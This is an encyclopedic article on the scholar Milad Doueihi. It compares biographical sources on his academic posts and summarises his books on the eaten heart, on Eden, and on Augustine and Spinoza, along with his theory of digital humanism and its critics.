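# Milad Doueihi: from the history of religions to digital humanism

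## Training, posts and the order of the books

Milad Doueihi, born in Lebanon in 1959, is a historian of religions who became known in France and Quebec as a theorist of digital culture. His books on religion deal with the human heart, the earthly paradise, and Augustine and Spinoza. He later held research chairs in digital culture at Université Laval in Quebec City and at Paris-Sorbonne. Few people have made that move, and Doueihi made it early. In *Milad Doueihi*, the Rotterdam art centre Kunstinstituut Melly counts him among the first to think of the digital as a culture rather than a technique.

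Most biographical sources on Doueihi are introductions to his talks and interviews, which are a paragraph long at most and disagree on several points. The fullest source is *Milad Doueihi*, a short biography from UCLouvain, the Belgian university that chose him for an honorary doctorate in 2018. It covers his nationality, education, teaching and books, but doesn't date any of his posts.

### Four terms

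Some of the disagreements come from people mixing up words that Doueihi keeps apart.

The history of religions is the academic study of religious texts, doctrines and practices as historical facts, without assuming that any of them is true. For example, a scholar can trace how Christians argued over grace (God's unearned help, on which salvation depends) without taking a position on whether anyone has received it. According to UCLouvain, Doueihi's work is on the modern West.

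Computing, *informatique* in French, is the science and engineering of computation and is rooted in mathematics. In *Pour un humanisme numérique*, Doueihi associates it with a fairly narrow range of operations, tied to calculation and performed on machines that were hard to access.

The digital, *le numérique*, is Doueihi's term for the social and cultural dimension of computing. In an interview with the journalist Jean-Benoît Nadeau, *La grande chance du numérique* (2012), he said that computing is a science and the digital is what that science became once society took hold of it. He put the tipping point at about 2007–2008. Before then, he said, people used computers for word processing, spreadsheets and moving data, whereas by 2012 some 80 per cent of use was social. He gave no source for the percentage, and it is probably an impression. He repeated the definition almost word for word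 to the University of Geneva's newspaper, in Le Journal de l'UNIGE's *Le numérique, plus qu'un outil, une nouvelle culture* (2016).

Digital humanities is the use of computing tools and methods in the humanities and social sciences, such as counting word frequencies across thousands of scanned novels. English speakers used to call the field "Humanities Computing". In *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011), Doueihi reads the change of name as a sign that scholars were moving away from statistics and towards methods closer to their own disciplines. He dates the field's supposedly official debut to the December 2009 congress of the Modern Language Association, the American society of literature and language scholars.

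*Digital humanism*, as distinct from the digital humanities, is Doueihi's thesis that the digital is a culture which changes what counts as human, and that scholars must study it from within, using humanist methods. The French terms, *humanités numériques* for the digital humanities and *humanisme numérique* for digital humanism, are easy to confuse.

### Origins and education

UCLouvain calls Doueihi an American born in Lebanon, and Nadeau says only that he is a native of Lebanon. The ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, in *Milad Doueihi*, calls him "Syrian-Lebanese", a description it copies from an online encyclopedia. Both descriptions can be right if one refers to citizenship and the other to family background, but no source explains the "Syrian" part. UCLouvain's version deserves more weight because the university was preparing to honour him and had some reason to get the description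 right.

The sources disagree more sharply about his education. UCLouvain describes Doueihi as a graduate of Cornell University but doesn't give the degree, subject or year. AcademicInfluence.com credits him with a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate in history, all from Université Paris Cité. That university took its present name only in 2022, when Doueihi was in his sixties. The degrees might be from one of the older Paris universities that merged to form it, but the site cites no record for any of them. Other evidence gives the Cornell claim some support. In spring 1984 Doueihi published an article, "The Traps of Representation", in *Diacritics*, a journal of literary theory edited at Cornell, and in summer 1986 he edited an issue of the journal called *The Metis of the Greeks*. These publications do not prove that he took a degree at Cornell, but they connect him with people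 there at about the age when he might have been a student.

### From Baltimore to Berlin

UCLouvain says that Doueihi taught at Johns Hopkins, in Baltimore, and in Britain before Laval, but it names no other university and doesn't say when he taught in Britain. He gave a seminar paper at the Maison française d'Oxford, a French research centre, in April 2009, but that doesn't show that he held a teaching post in Britain.

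Nadeau reports that in 1989 Doueihi was editor-in-chief of *Modern Language Notes*, which Johns Hopkins University Press publishes, so he was probably teaching at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore by the end of the 1980s. Nadeau adds that he discovered computing by putting the journal's contents online. Nadeau doesn't date this work, but it may have come several years before Doueihi's first book on religion, published in 1996.

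The American Academy in Berlin, a residential centre for visiting scholars and writers, lists Doueihi as a Berlin Prize Fellow for fall 2000, the only firm date among his early posts. Its entry also lists him as *directeur d'études associé*, associate director of studies, at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales, the Paris graduate school for the social sciences. The entry places that post before the Laval chair but gives no years, so he may have held it before or after the Berlin fellowship.

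The same entry lists books from 2011, so the academy must have written or revised it in that year or later. The title at the top, "Chair of Digital Cultures, Laval University", describes what Doueihi was doing then, although a reader could easily misdate it because it appears next to "Class of Fall 2000".

### The chair at Laval

In April 2012, Nadeau introduced Doueihi as holder of the *Chaire de recherche sur les cultures numériques*, the research chair on digital cultures. Two years later, Stephan-Eloise Gras interviewed him and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia for the online review *La Vie des idées*. The headnote to Gras's *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques* (2014), dated 30 June 2014, gives the same title for the chair. If the headnote was up to date, Doueihi held the post from April 2012 at the latest until about the middle of 2014. None of the biographies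 gives the chair's start or end year, its funder or its programme.

UCLouvain calls the Laval post the "Chair of Digital Humanism", which is very likely wrong. Nadeau and Gras, who were writing while Doueihi held the post, give a different name, and the American Academy in Berlin agrees with them. By the time UCLouvain wrote, Doueihi held a chair of digital humanism in Paris, and someone may have applied that title to the earlier job by mistake. Only UCLouvain says that Doueihi founded the Laval chair. No other source contradicts this, and a mistake of that kind about the name would not count against it.

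### The chair at Paris-Sorbonne

The earliest dated references to the Paris chair are from May 2016. Etre's *L'humanisme numérique vise à repérer ce qui peut être conservé* (2016), an interview in the 19–25 May issue of the weekly *L'Humanité dimanche*, presents Doueihi as holder of the "chaire d'humanisme numérique" at Paris-Sorbonne. In the same week, *Le Journal de l'UNIGE* mentioned a chair devoted to digital culture at "Sorbonne Universités", the alliance to which Paris-Sorbonne then belonged. So he seems to have moved from Quebec to Paris between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2016, though he may have held both chairs for a while.

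Kunstinstituut Melly calls it a chair of "Digital Humanities", the confusion described above. UCLouvain has "Humanum Chair of Digital Humanism". "Humanum" looks like a contraction of *humanisme numérique*. It also resembles Huma-Num, the French national infrastructure for digital research in the humanities, but no biography connects the chair with that body or names any other funder. The best evidence for the title is an undated workshop programme on the website of ObTIC, a digital humanities team at the Sorbonne itself. It lists Doueihi as professor at Paris-Sorbonne and director of the "Chaire Humanisme numérique", which agrees with Etre.

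Unlike the Laval post, the Paris chair has a stated purpose. *Digital technology*, a UCLouvain press release of 11 December 2017, describes Doueihi's mission as working out what digital changes in research practices imply for the human and social sciences. Le Journal de l'UNIGE adds that his team worked on literary as well as technical questions, and that he was most interested in the anthropological side.

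The press release also announced the honorary doctorate. UCLouvain had made digital worlds the theme of its academic year and chose three people to honour: Doueihi, Anant Agarwal of the online course platform edX, and Mitchell Baker of the Mozilla Foundation. The programme, *On the theme of digital culture*, scheduled the ceremony for the evening of Monday 5 February 2018 and a public discussion the next day between Doueihi and Aurore François, the historian and archivist who sponsored him. Both documents predate the ceremony, and UCLouvain's biography does not describe it, but nothing suggests that it did not take place.

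The Canadian theorist Arthur Kroker used the term "digital humanism" before Doueihi did. His essay "Digital Humanism: The Processed World of Marshall McLuhan" dates from 1995, and Doueihi cites it in his notes to *Pour un humanisme numérique*. Doueihi says he presented his own first sketch of the idea at the Oxford seminar in April 2009. UCLouvain's press release is therefore wrong to credit him with being the first to use the term, as is Kunstinstituut Melly to say he coined it, though he did give it a new and much broader meaning.

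Paris-Sorbonne merged with Université Pierre et Marie Curie on 1 January 2018 to form Sorbonne Université. UCLouvain's programme for February 2018 still used the old name. The biographies list no later post, so Doueihi's position since the merger is unclear.

### The books

Doueihi's books came out in a different order in French and English. The table compares the editions of those he wrote alone, up to 2013.

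| French title | French edition | English edition (Harvard University Press) |
|---|---|---|
| *Une histoire perverse du cœur humain* | Seuil, 1996 | *A Perverse History of the Human Heart*, 1997 |
| *Le Paradis terrestre* | Seuil, 2006 | *Earthly Paradise*, 2009 |
| *La grande conversion numérique* | Seuil, 2008; reissue with *Rêveries d'un promeneur numérique*, 2011 | *Digital Cultures*, 2011 |
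| *Solitude de l'incomparable* | Seuil, 2009 | *Augustine and Spinoza*, 2010 |
| *Pour un humanisme numérique* | Seuil, September 2011 | none listed |
| *Qu'est-ce que le numérique ?* | Presses universitaires de France, 2013 | none listed |

The French dates for the three books on religion come from Gras, and the date of the 2013 book comes from UCLouvain. The month for *Pour un humanisme numérique* comes from the colophon of its electronic edition, which the digital publishing cooperative publie.net put online on 8 May 2012. The exact date for *Digital Cultures*, 31 March 2011, comes from the bookseller BookCurl's record of the book.

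*Rêveries d'un promeneur numérique* ("Reveries of a digital walker") belongs to the 2011 reissue of *La grande conversion numérique*, though some bibliographies attach it to the 2008 edition. The American Academy in Berlin lists the two titles together with the ambiguous date "2011 [2008]". In his own footnotes, Doueihi cites the 2008 book as *La Grande Conversion numérique* alone and uses the double title for the 2011 book. He refers the reader to pages 286–291 of the 2011 book for his texts on WikiLeaks, the site that became world news in 2010 by publishing secret American documents.

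Gras lists *La grande conversion numérique* only under 2011, the date of the reissue, so the list shows three books on religion, ending in 2009, and then two on the digital. The English editions follow a similar order, with religion in 1997, 2009 and 2010 and the digital in 2011. Either sequence makes Doueihi look like a scholar who finished with one subject and took up another.

The first French editions do not fit that story, because *La grande conversion numérique* came out in 2008, a year before the book on Augustine and Spinoza. In 2009 Doueihi also presented digital humanism at Oxford in April and again at the Institut national d'histoire de l'art in Paris in December. He was bringing out work on both subjects at once, at least for a time.

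It is less clear how much the order of publication shows. Doueihi may have finished most of *Solitude de l'incomparable* before 2008, since a publication date only records when a book came out. The lists also contain no new book on religion after 2009, so the balance of his books did eventually shift away from the subject. In 2014 Gras reported that Doueihi was preparing a book on the concept of intelligence, but the latest of the digital essays that UCLouvain listed for the 2018 doctorate dates from 2013.

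## Books on the heart, paradise and divine election

### The early articles

Doueihi published articles for twelve years before his first book. The *Bibliografia selecta di Milad Doueihi* (2008), from the Fondazione San Carlo, a cultural foundation in Modena, begins with "The Traps of Representation" (1984), a twelve-page article in *Diacritics*. No source describes its argument.

In 1986 Doueihi edited an issue titled *The Metis of the Greeks*. Metis is the Greek word for cunning intelligence, the kind that reaches its goal indirectly, as a sailor does by tacking. The title matches *la mètis des grecs*, the subtitle of a 1974 book by the French classicists Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant, as listed in a bibliography at Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies. The issue was probably a response to their work.

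Some bibliographies describe "Hoc est sacramentum: Painting Blasphemy" (1994) as another issue he edited. Fondazione San Carlo lists it as a fifteen-page article in *Modern Language Notes*, which is more likely to be right because the entry gives page numbers. The Latin title echoes *hoc est corpus meum*, "this is my body", the words a priest speaks over the bread in the Eucharist. What Doueihi wrote in it about painting is unknown.

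By then he had been writing about eating for several years. "The Lure of the Heart" dates from 1990, "Elephantine Marriage: The Elephant and Devout Table Manners" from 1991 and "Cor ne edito" ("Eat not the heart") from 1993. Fondazione San Carlo also lists "Cultural Representations of Food" (1991) as an article, but it runs to more than 150 pages and includes the elephant piece, so it was probably an issue he edited.

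### The eaten heart

*A Perverse History of the Human Heart* takes up the same material. People once regarded the heart as the seat of the soul, and Doueihi asks how it acquired that meaning and how it lost it. The only available account of the whole book is the publisher's synopsis, which says that Doueihi starts with the myth in which the Titans devour the Greek god Dionysos. He then turns to medieval tales in which a jealous husband serves his wife her lover's heart, and then to Dante, Boccaccio and Francis Bacon's essay on friendship. In the essay, Bacon quotes "Cor ne edito" as a saying of Pythagoras and applies it to people who have no friend to confide in and so eat their own hearts.

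Doueihi seems to argue that Christians came to explain stories of perverse eating through the mystery of the Eucharist, and that the discovery of the circulation of the blood then took away the heart's symbolic role. He ends with Pascal, whose idea of an intuitive intelligence might still bring mysticism and science together in the heart.

One of the tales is the *Lai d'Ignaure*, a medieval French poem by Renaut. Brown University's *The "Lai d'Ignaure"* retells it and includes the interpretation from "The Lure of the Heart". Twelve ladies play a game in which one acts as priest and the others confess the names of their secret lovers. They all name the same man, Ignaure. They ambush him, and he escapes death by saying that he loves them all equally. They make him choose one, and the other eleven tell their husbands. The husbands have him killed, grind his heart and penis into a paste and serve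 it to the twelve women. When the women learn what they have eaten, they refuse to eat again and starve to death.

The husbands in this story trick their wives into eating their rival as a punishment, rather than eating him themselves to gain his strength, and the trick is itself a transgression. On this interpretation the meal is a perverted Last Supper, because the women eat a body and it brings them loss instead of redemption. The women nevertheless spoil the husbands' plan by starving to death, which makes their own bodies Ignaure's tomb and restores some of their dignity. Brown University does not separate Doueihi's interpretation from its own, but the poem gives the comparison with the Last Supper some support. There are twelve diners, as many as there were apostles, and the plot starts with a mock confession.

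The comparison works differently for another tale in the book, Brown University's *Le Roman du Châtelain de Coucilet et la Dame de Fayel*, in which a knight dying of a poisoned arrow orders a servant to cut out his heart and carry it to his lady. Her husband catches the servant and has the heart cooked for her. This story has one diner and no confession, but the knight gives his heart freely, which Ignaure never does, and in that respect he is closer to Christ at the Last Supper.

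In both stories, the woman's refusal to eat again gives the meal a different meaning from the one the husband intended. Brown University's *The Motif of the Eaten Heart*, which draws on two articles by Doueihi and one by the historian Jacques Le Goff, describes this as a change from sexual degradation to a funeral meal.

Fondazione San Carlo dates the French edition of the book to 1994, while Gras dates it to 1996. The foundation also lists "Cœur mangé, cœur raconté" ("Heart eaten, heart told"), a 1997 article by Patrizia Lombardo in the journal *Critique*. The article appears to be a review of the book, and its date fits Gras's better.

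### Eden and the philosophers

*Earthly Paradise* is about how philosophers interpreted Eden once scholars began, in the early modern period, to study the Bible with critical and historical methods. Doueihi discusses Spinoza, Leibniz, the French Protestant scholar Pierre Bayle and their contemporaries, and asks how modern debates about evil, free will and the origin of language grew out of philosophical interpretations of Paradise. This summary relies mainly on the publisher's description.

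The biblical story raises all three problems. God makes a good world, yet evil appears in it. Adam breaks a command that an all-knowing God must have known he would break. Adam also names the animals, so he either already has a language or invents one as he names them.

Kant and Nietzsche come at the later end of the history, and Doueihi contrasts their views of Paradise. Kant treats it as the place where reason began its slow progress away from error and superstition. In his 1786 essay on the beginning of human history, he argued that eating the fruit was the first time a human being followed reason instead of instinct. For Nietzsche, Paradise embodied the conflict between humanity and its own beliefs. Doueihi also covers Eden as a utopia, but says less about that than about its place in spiritual life and ethics.

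He had written about Bayle before. *Adam critique et historique* (1997), an article he wrote with M. Di Maio, is about Bayle's *Dictionnaire historique et critique*, a landmark of the early Enlightenment. The article's title applies the two adjectives in Bayle's title to Adam.

### Augustine, Spinoza and the chosen people

*Augustine and Spinoza* compares Augustine (354–430), a North African bishop whose doctrine of grace shaped Western Christianity, with Spinoza (1632–1677), a philosopher who was born into Amsterdam's Jewish community and identified God with nature. The book is 116 pages long in English and has a long chapter on Augustine and a much shorter one on Spinoza.

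The most detailed account of the book's argument is Carlos Fraenkel's review, *Augustine and Spinoza* (2011), in the online *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Fraenkel quotes the book throughout but rejects most of it. *Augustinian Studies* also reviewed the book that year, in *Augustine and Spinoza* (2011), as did the *Review of Metaphysics*, in a piece by Jamie Spiering.

Doueihi uses "election" to mean both the Jews' claim to be God's chosen people and what happened to that claim when Christians announced a new covenant. The new covenant extended the promise from one people to everyone and replaced laws imposed from outside with laws in every human heart.

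Doueihi connects election with interpretation because the Bible contains the claim of election, and anyone who wants to keep the Bible without accepting that claim must read it differently. So for him the question of election makes the Bible "the site of method", and method is "a practice of reading". He calls reading a political act because he sees it as "a determining choice that governs and informs the organization of the social".

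How people read the Law of Moses, for example, affects who belongs to the community and who may rule it. If the Law is God's standing command to Israel, Israel remains a separate people with its own obligations. Christians who read it as an allegory of Christ can claim its promises for the Church. If it was only the constitution of an ancient state, it binds nobody today, and preachers cannot govern by appealing to it.

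Doueihi sees some similarities between the two men. Both give priority to the New Testament, think that true religion is universal and inward, and attack superstition. He also says they share a method in approaching election and grace, but reach radically different conclusions.

Doueihi presents Augustine as above all an advocate of grace, for whom the possibility that God will intervene defines human nature. Obedience to God's will is the visible mark of grace, and reason too must submit to that will. Doueihi concludes that monarchic and theocratic power is the "mirror image" of divine justice, and that grace gives the Church and the Christian state their legitimacy. He thinks this is why Augustine denies that the non-Christian republic in Cicero's *De republica* could be just.

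Spinoza, as Doueihi presents him, defends the freedom to philosophise and to make one's own political choices. He regards the election of the Hebrews as an event confined to one place and period. He rejects allegory and reads scripture literally to show how much of it concerns a particular ancient people, and he contrasts it with a universal religion of reason. Augustine had attacked pagan cults and what he considered the Jewish superstition of taking the Law literally, but Doueihi's Spinoza dismisses every historical religion, including Christianity, as superstition. He wants a tolerant republic in the tradition of Cicero.

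Augustine disputes the election of the Jews in order to recover election for Christianity, through grace and the Incarnation (God becoming man in Christ). Spinoza treats the Jews' election as a fact of history and politics, and Doueihi thinks he does this to protect philosophy.

### Fraenkel's objections

Fraenkel agrees that neither man could accept the traditional Jewish idea of election, but he agrees with little else in the book. Judging by the passages he quotes, the book leaves most of his objections unanswered, though a few go too far.

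The most damaging objection is to the link between election and interpretation. Fraenkel finds no evidence that concern with election led Augustine to read the Bible as he did, and a good deal of evidence for another motive. Augustine had broken with the Manichaeans, who mocked the God of the Bible for having a human form and for creating evil. Allegory, which he learned from Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, gave him an answer to them. In chapter 3 of the *Theological-Political Treatise*, Spinoza rules out a chosen people because God is nature, and nature doesn't choose. Fraenkel concludes that this argument rests on metaphysics rather than on a way of reading scripture. Doueihi describes Spinoza's conclusion accurately, since the same chapter explains the election of the Hebrews by the success of their state, but that doesn't show that the problem of election produced the method of interpretation.

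Doueihi and Fraenkel are more evenly matched on politics. Fraenkel points out that Augustine thought no earthly city could be perfectly just, whatever its form of government, so his doctrine of grace does not make him an advocate of monarchy or theocracy. Some scholars even consider him a forerunner of the separation of church and state. That is too generous, since he defended using imperial law against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa. Still, his approval of coercion does not amount to the theory of theocracy that Doueihi's argument requires.

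Spinoza doesn't fit the contrast any better, because he wanted the sovereign to have complete authority over religion. He meant outward practice, not private belief, so Doueihi is right about the freedom to philosophise. But a state that controls public worship is very different from a republic founded on "tolerance and philosophical conversation". Fraenkel also cites the scholar Michael Rosenthal, who argues that Spinoza presented the ancient Hebrew state as a model for the Dutch. The Dutch saw themselves as a new chosen people, and Moses had separated the interpretation of the law from its enforcement. If Rosenthal is right, Spinoza used the idea of election for political purposes, whereas Doueihi describes him as only explaining it away.

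Doueihi also makes Spinoza too clear an enemy of Christianity. The *Treatise* opens with a verse from the New Testament, presents Christ as the embodiment of superhuman wisdom and gives theology an essential role in securing obedience. Commentators disagree about why. Leo Strauss thought Spinoza was bluffing to protect himself and society, while Graeme Hunter takes him for a kind of radical Protestant. Fraenkel thinks it is wrong to see Spinoza as a forerunner of the radical Enlightenment, but he concedes that this view is well established. Doueihi's fault was to take it for granted. To make it fit, he had to place Spinoza's Christ "outside religions" and split Spinoza's universal creed into a religious half that Spinoza rejected and a philosophical half that Spinoza sincerely held. Fraenkel finds no basis in Spinoza for either reading.

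Fraenkel suspects that a crude division between theology and philosophy lies behind all this, and it does not suit Augustine. Augustine made a philosophical case for faith, for instance. He argued that nobody can live rationally without wisdom or become wise without living rationally, and that the way out of this circle is to accept the rules of reason on trust at first, from someone who is already wise. His later doctrine of grace broke with Platonism, but he had reasons for it, and Fraenkel wants them examined.

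A smaller objection concerns Doueihi's use of the medieval poet Judah Halevi to represent the orthodox Jewish view of election. Halevi held that Jews differ from other people as much as human beings differ from animals. According to the historian Shlomo Pines, Halevi adapted this idea from Ismaili Shiite teaching about the imam, not from the Bible or the rabbis. Doueihi therefore measures Spinoza against an unusual view that Spinoza, who never mentions Halevi, may not have had in mind.

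### Following one notion

In all three books Doueihi follows a notion that keeps its name while its meaning changes, and he focuses on the texts in which someone gives it a new meaning. This lets him move between kinds of writing that scholars usually study apart, such as love stories and the theology of the Eucharist. Some authors appear in more than one book. The book on the heart ends with Pascal, for example, who returns in *Augustine and Spinoza*, where he reads the Hebrew Bible as testimony to the truth of Christianity.

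A history of this kind is most convincing when the historian can trace one text to the next, as with the tale of the dying knight. The tale passed into English in the romance *The Knight of Curtesey and the Lady of Faguell*, and James Howell retold it in 1634 in his *Familiar Letters*.

Augustine was also linked to Spinoza through the dispute among Dutch Protestants over free will and predestination, the doctrine that God has already decided whom to save. All the rival camps could appeal to Augustine because he had changed his mind on the question. Fraenkel finds it hard to imagine that Spinoza did not mean to intervene in this dispute, which also concerned election, though of persons rather than of a people. Doueihi uses Hobbes to show that biblical election was still debated in the seventeenth century, but he does not trace how Augustine's ideas reached Spinoza.

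## The digital as a culture: the books of 2008 and 2011

Doueihi wrote his first book on the digital in English and finished it in late 2006. Paul Chemla's French translation came out first, in 2008, as *La grande conversion numérique* ("The great digital conversion"). Harvard published the original in 2011 as *Digital Cultures*, with only minor corrections. In a review for the website the complete review, M. A. Orthofer (2011) found most of the examples still timely but noticed that Facebook was missing. Doueihi filled that gap six months later in *Pour un humanisme numérique* ("For a digital humanism"), which has a long chapter on online friendship.

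### Why a conversion

The title of the 2008 book compares the passage from print culture to digital culture with a change of religion. The philosopher Marcello Vitali Rosati (2011) explains the comparison in *Une philosophie du numérique*, a review of the later book. He writes that a new tool only requires people to learn how to use it, while the digital calls everyone from one culture to another and has the same universal ambition as the religions. Harvard's description of the 2008 book, reproduced by BookCurl, compares digital culture to religion "in the scope of its influence and power".

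Doueihi gave his own reasons in 2011, in *Pourquoi un humanisme numérique?*, the opening chapter of the second book. He regards religion and the digital as techniques of mediation and communication. Each changes how individuals relate to the community and brings an ethics with it. He sees something close to faith in the activism of the hacker group Anonymous. He also discusses the film *Tron* (1982), in which a tyrannical program treats loyalty to human "users" as heresy.

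The word "conversion" also has a technical sense, as in converting files from one format to another, and Doueihi uses it for the mass digitisation of archives too. The religious metaphor suits the reach of the change better than the way people enter digital culture, since converts usually choose their new faith and hardly anyone decided to join digital culture. Vitali Rosati describes it as a culture to which we have already converted.

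### Literacy, blogs, software and archives

Doueihi, who calls himself an "accidental digitician", asks a humanist's question in the 2008 book when he asks what it now means to be literate. In its review, Times Higher Education calls this "meta-literacy", as distinct from basic computer skills. Doueihi answers that online reading is "anthological". The editor of a printed anthology collects pieces from different works in one book. Online, readers combine pieces this way all the time. They quote, link and tag unrelated fragments, and share the result with people who have the same interests. They compare more than readers of print did, and they lose more of the original context. Because they also select and arrange, they do part of an author's work, and the distinction between author and reader weakens.

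For writers, too, a blog's text stays open through exchanges with readers, and a Wikipedia article never has a final version. Doueihi treats blogging communities as a kind of city, and uses the difference between Greek and Roman ideas of citizenship to ask what belonging to one involves. He doesn't think openness is always good, because the anonymous strangers who build up knowledge together on a wiki can also spread errors there.

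In his chapter on software, "Software tolerance in the land of dissidence", Doueihi uses the terms orthodoxy and heresy to describe the dispute between centralised development and free software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. The comparison is partly apt, because both disputes are about who may alter an authoritative text. He favours open standards and thinks proprietary ones undermine digital culture. He also argues that publishers' digital locks hamper the new medium without really protecting anyone's rights. In a *Nature* review quoted by Orthofer, George Rousseau thought Doueihi might be right that these quarrels come from the collapse of the old idea of an author.

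The last part of the book is about archives. Storage media such as floppy disks go out of use, and so do data formats. Doueihi regards the lack of proper archiving systems as an accident of history that early success and rapid change helped cause. He compares the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, with the records Google keeps. The Wayback Machine is limited but open to everyone, while Google's records must be enormous and include histories of what individuals looked at. He worries that a single closed company controls them.

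Times Higher Education called the idea of the anthology "profoundly useful" for the study of media and culture. It also agreed with Orthofer that the unrevised text has too little about social networks.

### Heritage and technology

In the opening chapter of *Pour un humanisme numérique*, Doueihi defines digital humanism as the result of a convergence between "our complex cultural heritage" and a technology that has become a place of social life, not as a nostalgic revival of an older humanism. He claims that the digital has become a civilisation, because it changes how people see objects, relationships and values. He adds that its technical side needs constant watching, since it serves economic interests.

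Doueihi uses the term "digital humanism" loosely. It sometimes means the convergence itself and sometimes the claim that current technology is a culture, and later in the chapter he calls it "a nascent discipline". A reader can accept that the convergence has happened without agreeing that it needs its own discipline.

Doueihi's argument starts with the digital file. Print owes much of its authority to the fact that the object, the material and, more or less, the concepts stay the same, and law and custom have developed around them. By contrast, anyone can in principle convert a digital file into several formats without changing how it looks or behaves for the user. He calls this apparent sameness a lure and sometimes a trap. A scanned page, for example, may look just like the printed one, but software can search it, copy it and break it into pieces. He therefore gives formats great importance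 as the basis of identity in digital culture. Interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data, is that culture's equivalent of freedom of expression and movement.

He then extends convertibility to people and their representations. This is a much bigger step, because nobody can check whether anything is lost between a person and an online profile the way an engineer can check a converted file.

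Doueihi argues that the digital changes space even more than time. He is replying to critics of digital life, who usually complain about speed, and he cites the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa's book on acceleration as an example. People now inhabit platforms much as they inhabit cities, a condition he calls "virtual urbanism". Computing was once a seated culture of desks, mice and pages, but people now carry their phones everywhere. Phones also bring the body back into computing, since people alter images directly with their fingers, search and dictate by voice, and see content that depends on their location.

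Doueihi illustrates his claim that a technology is part of a culture with an anecdote from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss. While ill in a New York hospital, Mauss realised that he had seen the nurses' way of walking before, at the cinema. Back in Paris, he noticed young Frenchwomen walking the same way. Film had carried a way of walking from one culture to another, and Doueihi expects mobile devices to do something similar.

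### A fourth humanism and a flexible rule

Doueihi takes his historical frame from a note that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote for UNESCO in 1956. Lévi-Strauss distinguished three humanisms, each of which began with a discovery and led to a new method. Doueihi adds digital humanism as a fourth.

| Humanism | Discovery | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Aristocratic (Renaissance) | Texts of classical antiquity | Philology, the critical study of texts and their language |
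| Bourgeois (nineteenth century) | Cultures of the East and Far East | Comparison, as in linguistics |
| Democratic (twentieth century) | All the activities of human societies | Structural anthropology |
| Digital | New digital objects, and old ones that the digital has changed | Humanist and technical methods together |

Doueihi's clearest example comes from the Renaissance, when a method for reading old texts weakened the Church. Lorenzo Valla used his knowledge of Latin and history to show that the Donation of Constantine, a document supporting the Church's claim to worldly power, was a forgery.

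The fourth row is harder to fill than the others. In his 2016 interview, Etre asked Doueihi what digital humanism had discovered. The closest answer in the 2011 chapter is that anthropologists once had to discover other people, and now the task is to discover ourselves differently. The ancient texts and distant societies existed before European scholars took an interest in them. But many of the new objects exist only because companies and users are still making them, so scholars of the digital have to study something that changes as they work.

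Doueihi takes his proposal for dealing with this from Aristotle, by way of the eighteenth-century Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico. Builders on Lesbos used a lead ruler that bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared it to a decision that adapts a general law to a case the lawmaker didn't foresee. Vico applied the image to the study of human actions, which he thought nobody could judge by a straight, rigid rule. Doueihi associates the idea with Vico's *New Science*, though the passage he quotes comes from an earlier work on methods of study.

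Doueihi thinks scholars must adapt their methods to the digital without discarding their training. He wants them to examine its history and vocabulary as a philologist would, because tags, categories and assumptions determine what a reader can find in an archive. These can make much of the material very hard to find, even when the archive is complete.

### The example of friendship

The chapter on friendship takes up a quarter of the book. Aristotle thought that close friends share their lives and that nobody can have many of them. Judged strictly by that standard, most of a person's 900 Facebook friends are not friends, which may well be true but doesn't explain what the 900 connections do.

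According to Vitali Rosati, Doueihi asks how the digital world took over the inherited idea of friendship, reshaped it and based a new way of organising social ties on it, and he refuses to measure online friendship against the older idea. Part of the answer, in the opening chapter, is that platforms simplified a Western idea of friendship and built their social life on it. They form the new relation partly from data about presence: where people are, when, and whether they are available. They also count friends, and the total becomes a measure of value.

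Doueihi uses the word *voisinage*, neighbourhood, for the kinds of closeness that platforms calculate. Two people may be neighbours because they live near each other or because they use similar words. Shops such as Amazon use this closeness to suggest purchases, and Facebook and Twitter extend it to people. An online friend is therefore someone the platform can count, locate and use as a basis for recommendations, whereas these things mattered little to Aristotle's idea of friendship.

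The flexible ruler explains more here than the rigid one, but a scholar who begins with friendship as platforms have redefined it will find it harder to say that the platforms have made friendship worse.

### The contrast with digital humanities

Vitali Rosati sharply distinguishes Doueihi's project from the digital humanities. He says scholars in that field treat digital technology as a set of tools and make it serve categories the humanities already have. He thinks this can't work, because the technology is changing the practices it is supposed to serve.

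A scholar in the digital humanities might count words in thousands of scanned novels and use the counts as evidence about the novels. A follower of Doueihi would also ask who chose which novels to scan, how the catalogue classifies them, and how turning novels into data affects reading.

*Pourquoi un humanisme numérique?* is less hostile to the digital humanities than the review suggests. Doueihi calls his title polemical "in a way", and he is scathing about the research topics Google chose when it funded work on its scanned books. But he also thinks scholars are beginning to think about the digital as well as with it, and he expects the challenge of inventing new tools and practices to turn the digital humanities into digital humanism. Vitali Rosati makes the two look more like opposites.

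### Is code neutral?

In one puzzling sentence of the chapter, Doueihi calls code "living" because it is never neutral, then adds in parentheses *comme le sont les algorithmes*, "as algorithms are". The most natural reading of the French is that algorithms are neutral and code isn't, but the phrase could also mean, more loosely, that algorithms, like code, are never neutral.

The context favours the first reading. Doueihi says that code contains universal mathematical abstractions but also cultural assumptions. He notes that programming languages take English as their model, and that choices of icons and categories come from Western habits. So he seems to be distinguishing an abstract procedure from the program that implements it. A sorting procedure works the same way whatever the list contains, but a programmer who builds it into a shop's website has to decide whether to put the cheapest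 goods first or the most profitable.

The distinction holds for sorting in the abstract, but not for most of what people now call algorithms. Someone who designs a method for ranking search results has to decide what counts as relevant before writing any code. Doueihi himself warns that classification systems contain prejudices. In a footnote to the same passage, he quotes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who considered algorithmic expression a special case of speech.

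### Where can a critic stand?

Vitali Rosati admires the book but raises a serious problem. Doueihi describes a culture that absorbs whatever it meets, and insists on studying it from within. If nothing remains outside that culture, it is unclear how a critic could judge it independently. Vitali Rosati connects this problem with Heidegger's criticism that every humanism risks confining human beings to a fixed definition. Here the digital world would supply the definition, and scholars could record its changes but not guide them.

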